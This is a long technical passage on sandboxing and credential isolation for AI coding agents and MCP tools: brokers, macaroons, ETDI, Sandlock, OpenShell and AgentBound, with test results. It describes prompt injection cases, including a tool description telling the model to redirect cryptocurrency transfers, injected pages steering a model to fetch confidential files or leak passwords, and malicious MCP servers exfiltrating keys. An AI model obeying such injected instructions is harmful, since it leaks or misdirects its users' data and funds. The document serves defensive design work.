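The agent runtime can instead request a new token for each task and let it expire a few minutes later. This works well when a leaked token isn't found right away, because it has expired by the time someone finds it in a log, a backup or a published repository.

A hostile tool that steals the token during the task can still use it immediately. At ten requests a second, a token that lasts ten minutes allows 6,000 requests, enough to copy a sizeable repository one file at a time. The token's scope limits how much damage the tool can do before it expires.

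Many authorization servers also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. If the refresh token is in the sandbox, an attacker who steals it can keep renewing access, so the access token's short life gives very little protection. The runtime should keep the refresh token outside the sandbox and give the tool only the access token.

GitHub's personal access tokens are a poor fit for this approach. The template sets their lifetimes in whole days, and a user can create only 50 fine-grained tokens. GitHub recommends GitHub Apps instead for larger-scale automation.

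### How a brokered request works

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds the secret to approved requests, so the tool never has it. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend this. In Anthropic's design, the broker is part of the egress proxy that also applies the network allowlist.

Suppose the documentation agent's repository tool runs in a container with no network access except a Unix socket that leads to the broker. A request for one source file could then go like this:

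1. The tool sends a `GET` request for `/repos/ana/project/contents/src/auth.py` through the socket. The request contains no credential.
2. The broker compares the host, method and path with the rules for this tool, which allow it to read this repository and nothing else.
3. The broker deletes any credential that the tool has supplied and adds the fine-grained GitHub token from its own store.
4. The broker opens an encrypted connection to GitHub, checks the site's certificate and sends the request.
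5. GitHub checks the token's expiry, repository and permission, then returns the file.
6. The broker records the request in its log and passes the file to the tool.

If the tool's code becomes malicious halfway through the task, its variables, files and memory contain no token. Step 3 also prevents a tool from logging in to a permitted site with a stranger's key and saving the user's data in the stranger's account.

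A broker can't add credentials to an encrypted request because it can't read the request. One solution is to decrypt the traffic at the proxy, which requires substitute certificates and carries risks. The other is to give the agent a purpose-built tool. Anthropic's example is a git tool that accepts commands inside the sandbox and forwards them to a service on the host, which adds the credentials and contacts the remote repository.

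A purpose-built tool needs no substitute certificates and can offer the agent fewer operations than the full API does, but someone has to write one for every service. Such a tool seems the better choice for an agent with a few well-known tools, while a proxy that decrypts traffic is more practical for a shell that may run anything.

### Requests that the broker should not have signed

A broker keeps the key secret, but it can't determine why the agent made a request. If a prompt injection causes the model to fetch a confidential design document from the permitted repository, the request looks the same as one the user wanted, so the broker adds the token and GitHub returns the document. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it.

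The attacker is still worse off than with a stolen key. Each request has to pass the broker's rules and appears in the log, the operator can limit the number of requests, and the misuse ends when the operator stops the agent. But these controls don't prevent misuse within the scope. Anthropic warns operators whose agents hold permissive credentials for an allowed site to make sure the agent cannot use the site to send data elsewhere.

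A broker also keeps many keys in one place, so a serious flaw in it could expose them all. It should therefore hold narrow tokens too. If the broker's rules mistakenly let a `DELETE` request through, GitHub will reject it if the token is read-only, but a classic token would allow the deletion.

### Macaroons: tokens that the holder can narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can restrict further, without contacting anyone, by adding restrictions called caveats. With an ordinary token, only the issuer can create a narrower version.

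The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone who has the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The service keeps a root key *k* and starts with an identifier for the token. Each caveat then uses the previous code as its key:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "repository = project")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

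The token consists of the identifier, the two caveats and the final code, s₂. To check it, the service repeats the calculation from *k*, compares its result with s₂ and confirms that the request satisfies both caveats.

The agent runtime could add "expires at 12:10" before giving the token to a tool, because computing s₃ requires only s₂ and the new text. The tool cannot remove that caveat, since it would need s₂ and has only s₃. It can add more caveats, but they can only restrict the token further. The runtime must keep the broader token outside the sandbox, and it should choose the caveats itself, because a model influenced by an injected instruction might leave them out.

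In principle, a caveat such as "path = README.md" could restrict a key to that file, but the service would still need code to check that condition.

Birgisson and colleagues measured a prototype and say that macaroons are as efficient and as easy to deploy as web cookies. They had cloud services in mind and ran no tests with AI agents. Computing a few codes takes hardly any time, so speed was unlikely to be the obstacle. Madden (2024) shows how OAuth's scope, audience and expiry can serve as caveats, with the earliest expiry taking effect, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Madden also considers the best-known macaroon library quirky and not widely liked.

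### ETDI: tokens for one version of one tool

Macaroons restrict what a token can do but don't establish which tool is using it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that ties a token to a particular tool. The supplier signs the tool's definition, which includes its name, description, arguments, version and required permissions. The client checks the signature, asks the user to approve the tool and stores a fingerprint of the approved definition. An identity provider then issues an OAuth token that contains the tool's identifier and version number. A tool that imitates the approved one cannot use the token, and a new version needs fresh approval.

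Bhatt and colleagues also add a policy engine, a program that uses the tool, the action, the resource and circumstances such as the time of day to decide whether to allow each call. It can also check which tool called which, to prevent a tool with few permissions from acting through a more powerful one.

There is little evidence for ETDI. Bhatt and colleagues provide pseudocode and link to demonstration code, but they don't measure how many attacks it stops or how much delay it adds. They expect some delay and considerable work managing keys and policies. Suppliers and client developers also need to adopt ETDI before it can protect many people.

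If a tool's definition has changed but its version number has not, the client in the pseudocode logs the change as tampering and then asks the user whether to approve the tool again. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so refusing the tool outright would be safer.

A valid signature also proves only who supplied the tool's definition. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose supplier, weeks after users approve it, changes its code to search their documents for financial information and upload what it finds. Their design can include a fingerprint of the tool's programming interface, which reveals changes to the requests the tool accepts. But the supplier can change the code without changing the interface, and the signature, version and token would remain valid. A sandbox that never gave the wallpaper tool access to the documents folder would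 still prevent the theft.

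## Giving each tool its own execution context

A sandbox has to permit everything that any program inside it needs, so every program inside gets all of those permissions. If the documentation agent's file tool and web-fetch tool share a container, the container needs both the source code and a connection to the manual's site. Either tool alone could then read the code and send it out. If the tools have separate containers, the code can get out only if the model passes it from one tool to the other.

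The boundary can enclose a whole session, one MCP server, one command or one stage of a task. The table shows what the web-fetch tool could reach in each case if its code became malicious.

| Boundary around | What shares it | What the web-fetch tool could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Whole session | The agent runtime and every tool | The source code, the README, every permitted site and any credentials in the session |
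| One MCP server | All the tools that server offers | The manual's site, plus the project's files if the same server also offers the file tool |
| One command | The command and the programs it starts | The manual's site and whatever files this command's limits include |
| One stage of a task | The tools and commands for that stage | The manual's site and any data that an earlier stage passed on |

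A boundary around the whole session takes the least work and protects the rest of the computer, but the agent runtime is inside it too. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that when all of Claude Code runs in sandbox-runtime, it must be able to write to the project, a temporary directory and its own configuration, and to connect to the model's provider. Every tool in the session then gets the same access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a container is the only boundary around Codex, the company's coding agent, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

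MCP servers are natural units to separate, because a local server is already its own process. AgentBound, for example, gives each server a container. But suppliers group tools by product, not by risk. A server for a code-hosting site might read strangers' comments, read private repositories and publish replies, so it has the whole trifecta by itself. Wang and Zheng suggest that a server start each tool call as a child process with limits for that tool, which requires no change to the agent's design.

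In OpenAI's agent service, some connections to MCP servers start in the user's environment, and others start in OpenAI's. A firewall around the user's sandbox has no effect on connections that start in OpenAI's environment.

Running each command in its own sandbox protects less than it appears to if every sandbox has the same permissions, because the files a command writes remain after it exits. If every command can write to the project, a compromised test program can alter a build script, which then runs with the permissions of whichever later command calls it.

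A stage groups commands that need the same data. The cloud version of Codex has a setup stage with network access and any secrets the user has configured, so that it can install the project's dependencies. The service then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. If an injected instruction takes effect in the agent's stage, the secrets are already gone and, by default, there is no network connection. A malicious package could still steal the secrets, because its installation script may run during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available.

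### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and is off by default. When the user turns it on, the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to each command and every program the command starts.

Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run inside the Claude Code process rather than as commands, and the process checks a separate list of permission rules before each use. Local MCP servers have the user's full access, and so do hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain points in a session.

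This is easy to get wrong because all these routes lead to the same files. Suppose a developer adds the folder with the SSH keys to the sandbox's list of unreadable paths. The command `cat` can no longer read the keys, but Anthropic notes that the built-in Read tool still can unless a separate permission rule blocks it. A malicious MCP server could read the keys despite both restrictions. Guidance from the University of Vermont gives the same warning about shell commands and file tools.

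Claude Code can hide credentials from a command by removing chosen variables from the command's environment, or by replacing a token with a placeholder and having Claude Code's proxy insert the real one into approved requests. These settings cover only sandboxed commands and only the credentials that the user lists. A different setting strips credentials from all the programs Claude Code starts.

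Claude Code applies mostly the same limits to every sandboxed command. One set of file rules covers all of these commands in a session, including those from subagents, the extra agents it starts for parts of a task. A subagent whose only job is to look something up can therefore run commands that edit the project.

Network access can be scoped more finely, to a single command. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model lists the hosts that a command needs, and a second model reviews the list along with the command. If the reviewer approves, Claude Code opens those hosts for that command only. This approximates least privilege well, but an injected instruction may already have influenced the model that wrote the list, so the protection depends heavily on the reviewer.

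Exceptions can undo the separation. Docker commands don't work inside the sandbox, so a user may list them as commands to run outside it, with full access. Many programs exempted this way read their instructions from a project file that the sandboxed agent can usually edit. Anthropic recommends exception patterns that match as few commands as possible.

Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work. Isolating all of Claude Code, not just the commands it runs, closes most of the gaps. Another option is to wrap a single MCP server in sandbox-runtime with its own allowed files and domains, which would suit the documentation agent. The command sandbox can also run inside a container, but if the container has no special privileges, the sandbox needs a weaker mode. Anthropic advises using that mode only when something else already provides the isolation.

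### Fewer permission prompts

This design explains the 84% fall in permission prompts that Anthropic reported from its internal use. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, because the operating system limits what they can do. Commands that run outside the sandbox still go through the usual checks.

Anthropic doesn't say how many users or sessions it measured, over what period, or how it counted. The figure is believable, since the setting removes most prompts, but it measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. It also dates from the sandbox's launch, when Claude Code asked a person about most actions. Auto mode has since become the default, so a new user would probably see a different change in the number of prompts.

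### Codex and OpenShell

In its default mode, Codex runs commands in a sandbox from the start, so they can write only to the project and temporary directories and have no network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the boundary as covering Codex's built-in file operations as well as commands, and programs such as git and test runners inherit it. Codex therefore avoids Claude Code's mismatch between `cat` and the Read tool.

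The coverage has much the same limits, though. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that MCP servers, connectors to other apps, and browser control each have their own controls. One is an approval prompt that always appears when a tool's action is labeled destructive. The tool's supplier provides that label, and the supplier of a malicious tool has no reason to do so.

Codex also handles failure more strictly than Claude Code does by default, refusing to run a command if macOS cannot enforce the chosen limits. However, Codex's older configuration style has separate switches for network access and filtering, so a user who turns on access but forgets filtering gives every command an unrestricted connection.

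OpenShell, an open-source system from NVIDIA, sandboxes each session as a whole and can run a complete agent such as Claude Code or OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* explains that a supervisor starts first inside each sandbox, applies the limits and then launches the agent as a restricted child process. MCP servers and hooks that the agent starts locally therefore also run inside the sandbox. The supervisor also forwards the agent's requests to the model, so the agent doesn't need to hold the provider's key.

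All the tools in an OpenShell sandbox share one set of file permissions, which can't be changed without rebuilding the sandbox, but network access can differ between programs. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes rules that name both a destination and the programs that may connect to it. A rule could let git reach a code-hosting site without giving a Python script in the same sandbox that access. When a program opens a connection, the proxy uses the kernel to identify its executable. The proxy also stores a fingerprint of each executable at first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. It doesn't check why the program is running, so it would not stop an agent that an attacker has misled into misusing git.

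| | Claude Code's command sandbox | Codex's local sandbox | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encloses | Shell commands | Shell commands and built-in file operations | The whole agent and what it starts |
| Local MCP servers | Outside | Under separate controls | Inside |
| File limits | Shared by all commands | Shared by all commands under one profile | Shared by the whole session |
| New destinations | The user or a reviewing model decides | Off until the user allows access | An operator decides, for the life of the sandbox |

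The last row matters in long sessions because an OpenShell operator who approves a site for one job leaves it open for every later job in that sandbox, subject to the rule about programs. According to NVIDIA's documentation from before version 0.1.0, rules about HTTP methods and paths only log violations by default, until the operator switches them to blocking. This is useful for testing, but a read-only rule left on the default setting still lets forbidden requests through.

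OpenShell's boundary has the most complete coverage of the three, but its file limits are the least specific. For the documentation agent, OpenShell would stop a malicious MCP server from reading the developer's keys, which Claude Code's command sandbox would not do. However, OpenShell would not stop the web-fetch tool from accessing the source code.

### How Sandlock decides what to check and when

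Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock, their Linux sandbox for developers' machines, to give each command or stage its own limits. It is about 7,000 lines of Rust. The program that runs the agent supplies a policy for each command, and Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where it can do so reliably.

Some rules can be fixed before a command starts, such as which directories the command may read, which TCP ports it may use and which system calls it may never make. Sandlock sets these rules through Landlock and a seccomp filter, and the kernel enforces them without a supervisor. Other rules depend on what the command does as it runs, such as which server it contacts or which arguments it passes to another program. For these, the filter uses seccomp notification to pause the system call while a supervisor process checks it. Sandlock refuses any action that neither the kernel nor the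 supervisor can check without a race condition.

The start-up order matters:

1. Sandlock creates a child process for the command.
2. The child restricts itself with Landlock and loads its filter.
3. It waits for the supervisor, which runs in the parent process, to signal that it is ready. Without this pause, the command could start before anything was available to judge its calls.
4. The child loads the command's program. An ordinary file read then goes straight to the kernel, while a connection to a named host goes to the supervisor.

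A mistake in the supervisor cannot remove the child's Landlock rules, but it could still cause harm because the supervisor performs some actions for the command with its own permissions.

Sandlock looks up each permitted host once, at the start, and keeps that address. The address could go out of date in a long session, but this matters less when every command gets a new sandbox and most finish within seconds. Sandlock can't support wildcards such as `*.example.com` because they have no definite address to look up.

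The agent runtime can also attach a function that the supervisor calls when certain events occur, which can tighten the policy while the command runs. Wang and Zheng give the example of a JavaScript project in which `npm install` needs the network to fetch packages, but the tests that follow do not. When the supervisor detects the test program starting, the function can withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

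The function might look for a suspicious program name, such as `curl`. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on that check as a limit, because hostile code can rename a program or include its own version. Removing network access after installation works whatever the program is called. A malicious installation script would still run while the connection is open, so the install step shouldn't have access to anything private.

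Sandlock can hold back a command's file changes, too. The supervisor sends writes to a separate layer, and the command reads files as if its changes had already been made. When it exits, the runtime can apply the changes, discard them or set them aside for inspection. The documentation agent's user could read the new README before it replaced the old one. Network requests cannot be undone this way, and Wang and Zheng leave the idea of delaying them until they are approved to future work.

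### Two stages joined by a pipe

A pipe carries the output of one program to the input of another. Sandlock can put a different sandbox at each end. In Wang and Zheng's example, the task is to convert the text of a private table, stored in `/opt/data/secret.csv`, to capitals.

| Command | Job | Directories it may read |
|---|---|---|
| `cat` | Print the private file | `/usr`, `/lib` and `/opt/data` |
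| `tr` | Convert lower-case letters to capitals | `/usr` and `/lib` |

Both commands can read the system directories, which contain the programs and libraries they need. `cat` opens the private file and writes its text into the pipe. `tr` reads the text from the pipe, converts it and returns the result. If `tr` is malicious and tries to open the file itself, Landlock blocks the attempt because `tr`'s policy doesn't grant access to `/opt/data`.

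`tr` cannot open the file, but it receives the file's full contents through the pipe. The boundary therefore protects only everything else in `/opt/data` and any later version of the file. If `tr` had network access, it could send the table anywhere its network rules allowed, so denying it network access is as important as denying it access to the directory.

The pattern becomes more useful when the upstream command reduces the data. If it passed on only the column headings, a compromised downstream command would never receive the rows. The developer has to decide the minimum data the next stage needs, since Sandlock can't determine this.

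### Ten checks and three speed tests

Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, each of which had a known right answer. Four checks tested reading and writing inside and outside the permitted directories. Two tried to connect to a listed and an unlisted host, and two tested whether one stage could read a private directory while the neighbouring stage could not. The last two exceeded a process limit and a 64-megabyte memory limit.

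These checks show that the main features work when a program makes a forbidden request in the ordinary way. They are closer to a feature check than a security test, since none of them involves an attacker trying to get around the supervisor. Kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources were out of scope. Wang and Zheng also built the system they tested, so an independent attempt to break it would be more informative than ten more checks like these.

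The speed tests ran on a six-core workstation with 8 gigabytes of memory:

- Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the trivial command `echo`, which took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock. Each figure is the median of 20 runs after a warm-up.
- Redis, which Sandlock hardly slowed, reached only about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker. In Sandlock, 99% of requests finished within 0.51 milliseconds, against 0.49 outside the sandbox. These are medians of five runs, each with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients.
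- A short message and its reply took 19 microseconds in Docker, against 55 under Sandlock's supervisor, because the kernel handled Docker's established connections directly. The slowest 1% in Sandlock took at least 114 microseconds, up from 33 without a sandbox.

The start-up result is the strongest evidence for isolating each command separately. An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute would spend about 8 seconds per minute starting Docker containers, but less than 0.2 seconds starting commands in Sandlock. Keeping one container open would avoid much of the delay, but all 30 commands would then share it.

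Bubblewrap is a closer competitor to Sandlock than Docker is. It is a small program that sets up namespaces without administrator rights, and both Claude Code and Codex use it on Linux. Wang and Zheng's feature comparison lists a start-up time of about 30 milliseconds for tools of this type, but they did not benchmark them. If that figure is right, Sandlock's advantage over current coding agents is closer to five times than the 44 times reported against Docker, and few users would notice it.

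The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel mostly enforces without the supervisor. It therefore provides little evidence about a policy that sends many calls to the supervisor, the case the message test measured.

Sandlock can also prepare a program once and copy it into many confined workers. It created 1,000 of them in about 530 milliseconds. At that speed, an agent that reads hundreds of untrusted files could use a separate worker for each one, so one malicious file could not affect how the agent reads the others.

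### The text that passes between stages

The documentation agent could work in two stages. A fetching stage could connect to the manual's site but would have no access to the source code. A writing stage would have access to the code and the README but no general network access. A one-way pipe would carry the manual's pages to the writing stage.

A malicious web-fetch tool could not read any code. If a page contained an injected instruction to send the code to a stranger, the writing stage could not carry it out. But the page's text would still reach the model in that stage. The model could repeat the page's false statements in the README, or follow an instruction to copy a password from the code into the README. The password would become public when the developer published the file. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what each stage can do but not what the pipe carries, so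 it has to be combined with methods that track where data came from.

The separation also fails if one conversation with the model directs both stages, because the model then has the code in its context while it chooses which addresses to fetch. Willison's dual-LLM pattern avoids this by having a model without important permissions read the untrusted text, which the model with those permissions never reads. CaMeL, a later design that Wang and Zheng also cite, makes a similar division. Both designs assume that something enforces the limits on each part, and Wang and Zheng intend Sandlock to do this.

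A stage that contains a model cannot be offline unless the model runs on the same machine. Otherwise, it needs a route to the provider, preferably one like OpenShell's that keeps the key outside the sandbox. The provider also receives whatever the model reads. Anthropic points out that a sandbox doesn't change this, so a company that cannot share its code with a provider needs a different arrangement for the model.

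### Choosing where to divide the work

The fetching stage needs a list of pages to get, but the agent often has to read the code to find out which parts of the manual are relevant. The user could choose the pages in advance. Alternatively, a stage that reads the code could send page names to the fetching stage, but those names could carry private data out. A check that accepts only names from the manual's index would limit how much data could leak this way.

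Sandlock enforces the stages that a developer specifies, but Wang and Zheng do not claim that it can find the right division. It does not prove that the untrusted stage never needs the network, or that the connected stage never needs private data. If a developer gives the fetching stage access to the whole project, perhaps to get past an error, Sandlock will allow that access.

Some tasks can't be divided into separate stages. A coding agent fixing a bug may read private code, search the web for an error message, try what it finds and search again within a few minutes. Wang and Zheng observe that a legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted content and outside communication together. Strict stages would repeatedly interrupt such an agent, and its user would probably turn them off. Limiting one of these three is more realistic. By default, for example, Codex searches a stored index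 of the web instead of live pages. This reduces its exposure to text that an attacker has just planted, although OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

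## Writing a sandbox's limits in a machine-readable file

So far, the documentation agent's limits are set in a `docker run` command, a proxy's list of domains and a page of token settings on GitHub. A sandbox specification collects such limits in a file that a program can read and enforce. Suppliers can ship the file with a tool, and a reviewer can compare two versions before approving a change. But the file works only if the kernel, the proxy or the container runtime can check the limits it describes, and what they can check often matches those limits less closely than it seems to.

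### Subject, resource, action and default

A program can enforce a rule only if it can decide each request without human judgement. "The agent may read the code" is too vague for that. For the file tool, an enforceable version names a subject (the process that runs the file tool), a resource (`/home/ana/project/src`) and an action (reading). The policy also needs a default for requests that no rule covers, such as reading `/home/ana/.ssh`.

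Many formats have no field for specifying which program the limits apply to. The limits then apply to whatever program someone starts with the file, so giving each tool its own limits requires a separate file for each tool.

Resources are hard to name clearly because the same path can mean different things in different settings. Anthropic explains that a single dot stands for the project directory in Claude Code's project settings, but for Claude Code's own configuration directory in the user's personal settings. Similarly, `/tmp/build` is an absolute path in the sandbox's lists but a path inside the project in the permission rules for the built-in file tools. A developer who copies a line from one list to the other could protect a folder that doesn't exist.

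Claude Code treats at least one kind of ambiguous entry cautiously. The entry `::1:443` could be a single IPv6 address, or the address `::1` followed by port 443. Claude Code blocks both if the entry is in a list of forbidden destinations. In a list of permitted destinations, it never allows more than the user wrote and may drop the entry.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a fuller manifest for a file server, adding the tool's version, the type of each argument, an expiry date for the permissions and the publisher's signature. The sketch is an illustration that nobody has tested in production, but the expiry date is sensible because people rarely remove permissions that a tool has stopped using.

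### AgentBound's vocabulary

AgentBound, the access-control system that the documentation agent comes from, borrows its approach from Android. An Android app declares the permissions it may need in a manifest, and the phone enforces them. To make a similar list for MCP servers, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 research papers and matched each one to the nearest Android permissions. They then compared the result with macOS permissions, dropped entries that make sense only on a phone, such as body sensors, and merged overlapping ones. Finally, they added environment variables, processes and the clipboard, which desktop programs often use.

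| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read; write or create; delete |
| System | Read environment variables; set them; run operating-system commands; list, stop or interact with processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections; incoming connections; Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera; microphone; speaker; screen capture |
| Other | Location; notifications; read the clipboard; write to it |

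A short, fixed vocabulary makes tools easy to compare and lets a program reject a manifest that contains any other term. But some entries are much riskier than others. Permission to run operating-system commands can include almost everything else in the table, while permission to show notifications does little harm.

A more detailed vocabulary can be misleading. When a model used Android's full permission list to describe real MCP servers, it gave a few of them permissions such as reading text messages. Bühler and colleagues looked at the code and found that these servers controlled a separate phone through Android's debugging tool. On the computer itself, they only needed to run commands.

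### Two manifests for the documentation agent

An AgentBound manifest is a JSON file with a short description in English and a list of capabilities. In outline, the file tool's manifest looks like this:

```
{
  "description": "Reads and writes local files",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

The web-fetch tool needs only one capability:

```
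{
  "description": "Fetches pages from websites",
  "capabilities": ["mcp.ac.network.client"]
}
```

Neither manifest contains a path or an address, because the supplier writes it without knowing whose computer the tool will run on. On its first run, the agent turns each general capability into a specific permission and asks the user to approve it.

| Manifest entry | What the user approves | How AgentBound enforces it |
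|---|---|---|
| `filesystem.read` | Reading `/home/ana/project/src` | A read-only mount |
| `filesystem.write` | Writing to `/home/ana/project/README.md` | A writable mount |
| `network.client` | Connecting to `https://docs.example.org` | Firewall rules for the site's addresses |
| No entry for environment variables | Nothing | The container receives none of the user's variables |

A tool gets only what its manifest declares and its user approves. If the agent requests an environment variable for the file tool, AgentBound stops the launch because the tool's manifest has no entry covering the request.

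The narrowing in the middle column provides most of the protection. A manifest that lists only `filesystem.read` would suit a tool that steals private keys as well as one that reads source code. This makes the approval step a weak point, because a tired user could approve access to the whole home directory and AgentBound would enforce that.

To reduce the number of prompts, a supplier can list fixed permissions in the manifest, such as the address of a service that the server always contacts, and the agent's developer can import them. Somebody still has to read the list, because a malicious supplier could include its own address. Users have to approve permissions such as directories every time, because these change between runs.

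### From the manifest to a running container

AgentBound's enforcement program, AgentBox, runs each MCP server unmodified in a Docker container. It mounts the approved files and directories and passes in only the approved environment variables. A script inside the container then installs the server's package from a public registry. Next, the script looks up the addresses of the permitted sites and adds them to the container's firewall, which then blocks all other traffic.

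The order of these steps appears to leave a gap. Docker attaches mounts when it creates a container, so the user's files are present during the installation, when the network is still open. As in Codex's setup stage, a malicious installation script could read those files and send them over the network. An operator could avoid this by building the container's image in advance, without the user's files.

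The container also enforces limits less precisely than the manifest states them. When the user approves one site, the firewall permits every site at the same IP address. The vocabulary has separate permissions for writing and deleting, but Bühler and colleagues allow an implementation to combine them, and mounting a directory as writable permits both.

AgentBox has fine-grained controls for files, environment variables and network connections, the capabilities that real servers use most. A container's access to a camera or microphone is all or nothing, and some systems don't support it at all. Bühler and colleagues suggest that a trusted companion program on the user's computer could apply finer limits to these devices.

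### Generating manifests for 296 servers

Thousands of MCP servers have no manifest, and few suppliers will write one for a system that hardly anyone uses yet. Bühler and colleagues therefore built a generator, AgentManifestGen. A small model, GPT-5 mini, reads a server's code and documentation five times and writes a draft manifest each time, with a reason for every capability. A larger model, GPT-5, which can also read the code, then combines the five drafts. This second step mostly removed capabilities that the server did not need.

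They took the 300 most popular servers in PulseMCP, a public catalogue, and generated manifests for the 296 they could download. Generating two sets, one with their own vocabulary and one with Android's, cost $99.25. In the set with their own vocabulary, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing connections, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% wrote them.

Environment variables often hold keys, and one developer objected that a server should be able to read only the variables it uses. AgentBound narrows the permission this way, but only when the user approves it.

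Bühler and colleagues posted the manifests to the public issue pages of the 96 most popular servers and asked the developers whether the manifests were correct and complete.

| Developers' response | Servers |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 (74%) |
| Accepted the manifest | 17 |
| Rejected it as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still discussing it | 4 |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 80.9%, which matches 17 acceptances out of 21 clear answers. With only 21 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical. They may not have been, since developers who were pleased with a manifest may have been more or less likely to reply. The other 200 servers had no such check by their developers.

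The developers reported no missing capabilities, but a comparison with handwritten manifests found some. Two authors split 48 of the same servers evenly and wrote manifests for them by hand, spending about 20 minutes on each. With 17 possible capabilities per server, there were 816 yes-or-no entries to compare. (The published vocabulary has 18 capabilities, so the comparison may have counted writing and deleting as one.) The generated manifests agreed with the handwritten ones on 787 entries, or 96%.

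That percentage overstates how useful the generator is in practice, because a sandbox needs the whole manifest to be right. Twenty of the 48 manifests differed from the handwritten version, 14 of them in one place. The worst, for a server called Clerk, left out four capabilities.

Most of the 816 entries are also permissions that a server obviously doesn't need, such as Bluetooth, so agreeing on them is easy. Judging by the shares above, the 48 servers need perhaps 150 to 190 capabilities between them. The generator missed 23, or roughly one in seven. Bühler and colleagues report that it found 96% of the needed capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with 23 omissions unless the figure also counts permissions that were correctly left out.

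Of the 29 differences, 23 were missing permissions and six were unneeded ones. Missing permissions are the safer error under default denial, provided that a user who runs into one adds only that permission.

The handwritten manifests are also an imperfect standard. Two people split the servers between them, so only one examined each server, and both were testing their own system. The sample consisted of popular servers, which are probably better documented than most.

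None of these checks covered the specific directories, variables and addresses that users approve, which determine most of the protection. The generator can produce a useful first draft in a few minutes. Before relying on the draft, a developer should run the tool through its normal work in the sandbox and then try removing each permission that looks unnecessary. Developers should take more care with a server that might be malicious, because its supplier also wrote the code and documentation that the generator reads.

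### Attacks inside and outside the permissions

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key. It succeeded without a sandbox. When its network access was blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When its file access was also restricted, it could not read the key.

They then tested 14 harmful or vulnerable servers from two public collections. Four came from a study of attacks on MCP:

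| Server | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A maps server that secretly contacts a different address | Blocked | The user had not permitted that address |
| A weather server that does the same | Blocked | The user had not permitted that address |
| A time server whose description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers | Not blocked | A different tool made the transfer, using access it already had |
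| A chat server that runs hostile text as a database command | Not blocked | The server needed the database to work |

The other ten came from a set of deliberately vulnerable servers for security training. AgentBox blocked six of the attacks and failed to block three. One server combined several attacks, and the result depended on which one was used.

AgentBox stopped attacks that needed a file, program or address outside the tool's permissions, but not attacks that misused something the tool was allowed to reach or that only changed what the model wrote.

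The tests show that the container enforces a suitable policy, but not that people will choose one. The researchers wrote the manifests for the ten training servers themselves during testing, and one tester approved the permissions. None of the servers was designed to break out of Docker, and Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in Docker or the Linux kernel could bypass the whole system.

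### What AgentBound costs to run

A container adds a noticeable delay when a server starts and almost none afterwards. Averaged over five runs, it added between 89 and 321 milliseconds to the start times of five test servers on a MacBook Pro, and between 181 and 433 milliseconds on a Linux virtual machine. The maps server's start time increased the most proportionally, from 76 to 395 milliseconds on Linux.

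After start-up, reading a variable, reading or writing a file and fetching a web page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. An MCP server usually starts once and then handles many requests, so few people would notice the delay. The start-up figures exclude the time to download and install packages, so a first launch would take longer.

### Four other formats

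AgentBound's manifest describes a tool's general needs. Several other formats describe a particular sandbox in more detail, and the design of each depends on the system that enforces it.

Sandbox-runtime, the package behind Claude Code's sandbox, reads a JSON file with lists of paths and domains. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* includes a complete example for agents that work on GitLab's build machines. The example lets the agent connect to GitLab's domains and the local machine, and write to the working directory and `/tmp`. It blocks writes to the settings file's directory so the agent can't loosen its own limits. It hides only `~/.ssh`, which is reasonable on a temporary machine with little else to steal, but would leave far too much exposed on a developer's laptop.

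NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* describes the policy files for OpenShell, the system that sandboxes a whole agent. They are written in YAML, a format that uses indentation instead of brackets. The network part for the web-fetch tool could look like this:

```
network_policies:
  manual:
    endpoints:
      - host: docs.example.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
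        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /v2/**
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/web-fetch
```

This file has all four parts of an enforceable rule. The subject is the program under `binaries`, the resource is one section of one site, the action is `GET`, and OpenShell refuses any connection that the policy doesn't list.

The Open Container Initiative (OCI), which sets standards for containers, publishes a specification for the configuration file that a runtime such as runc receives before it starts a container. Docker translates the options of a `docker run` command into a file of this kind. The file is long and contains precise settings for mounts, accounts, Linux capabilities, memory and system calls.

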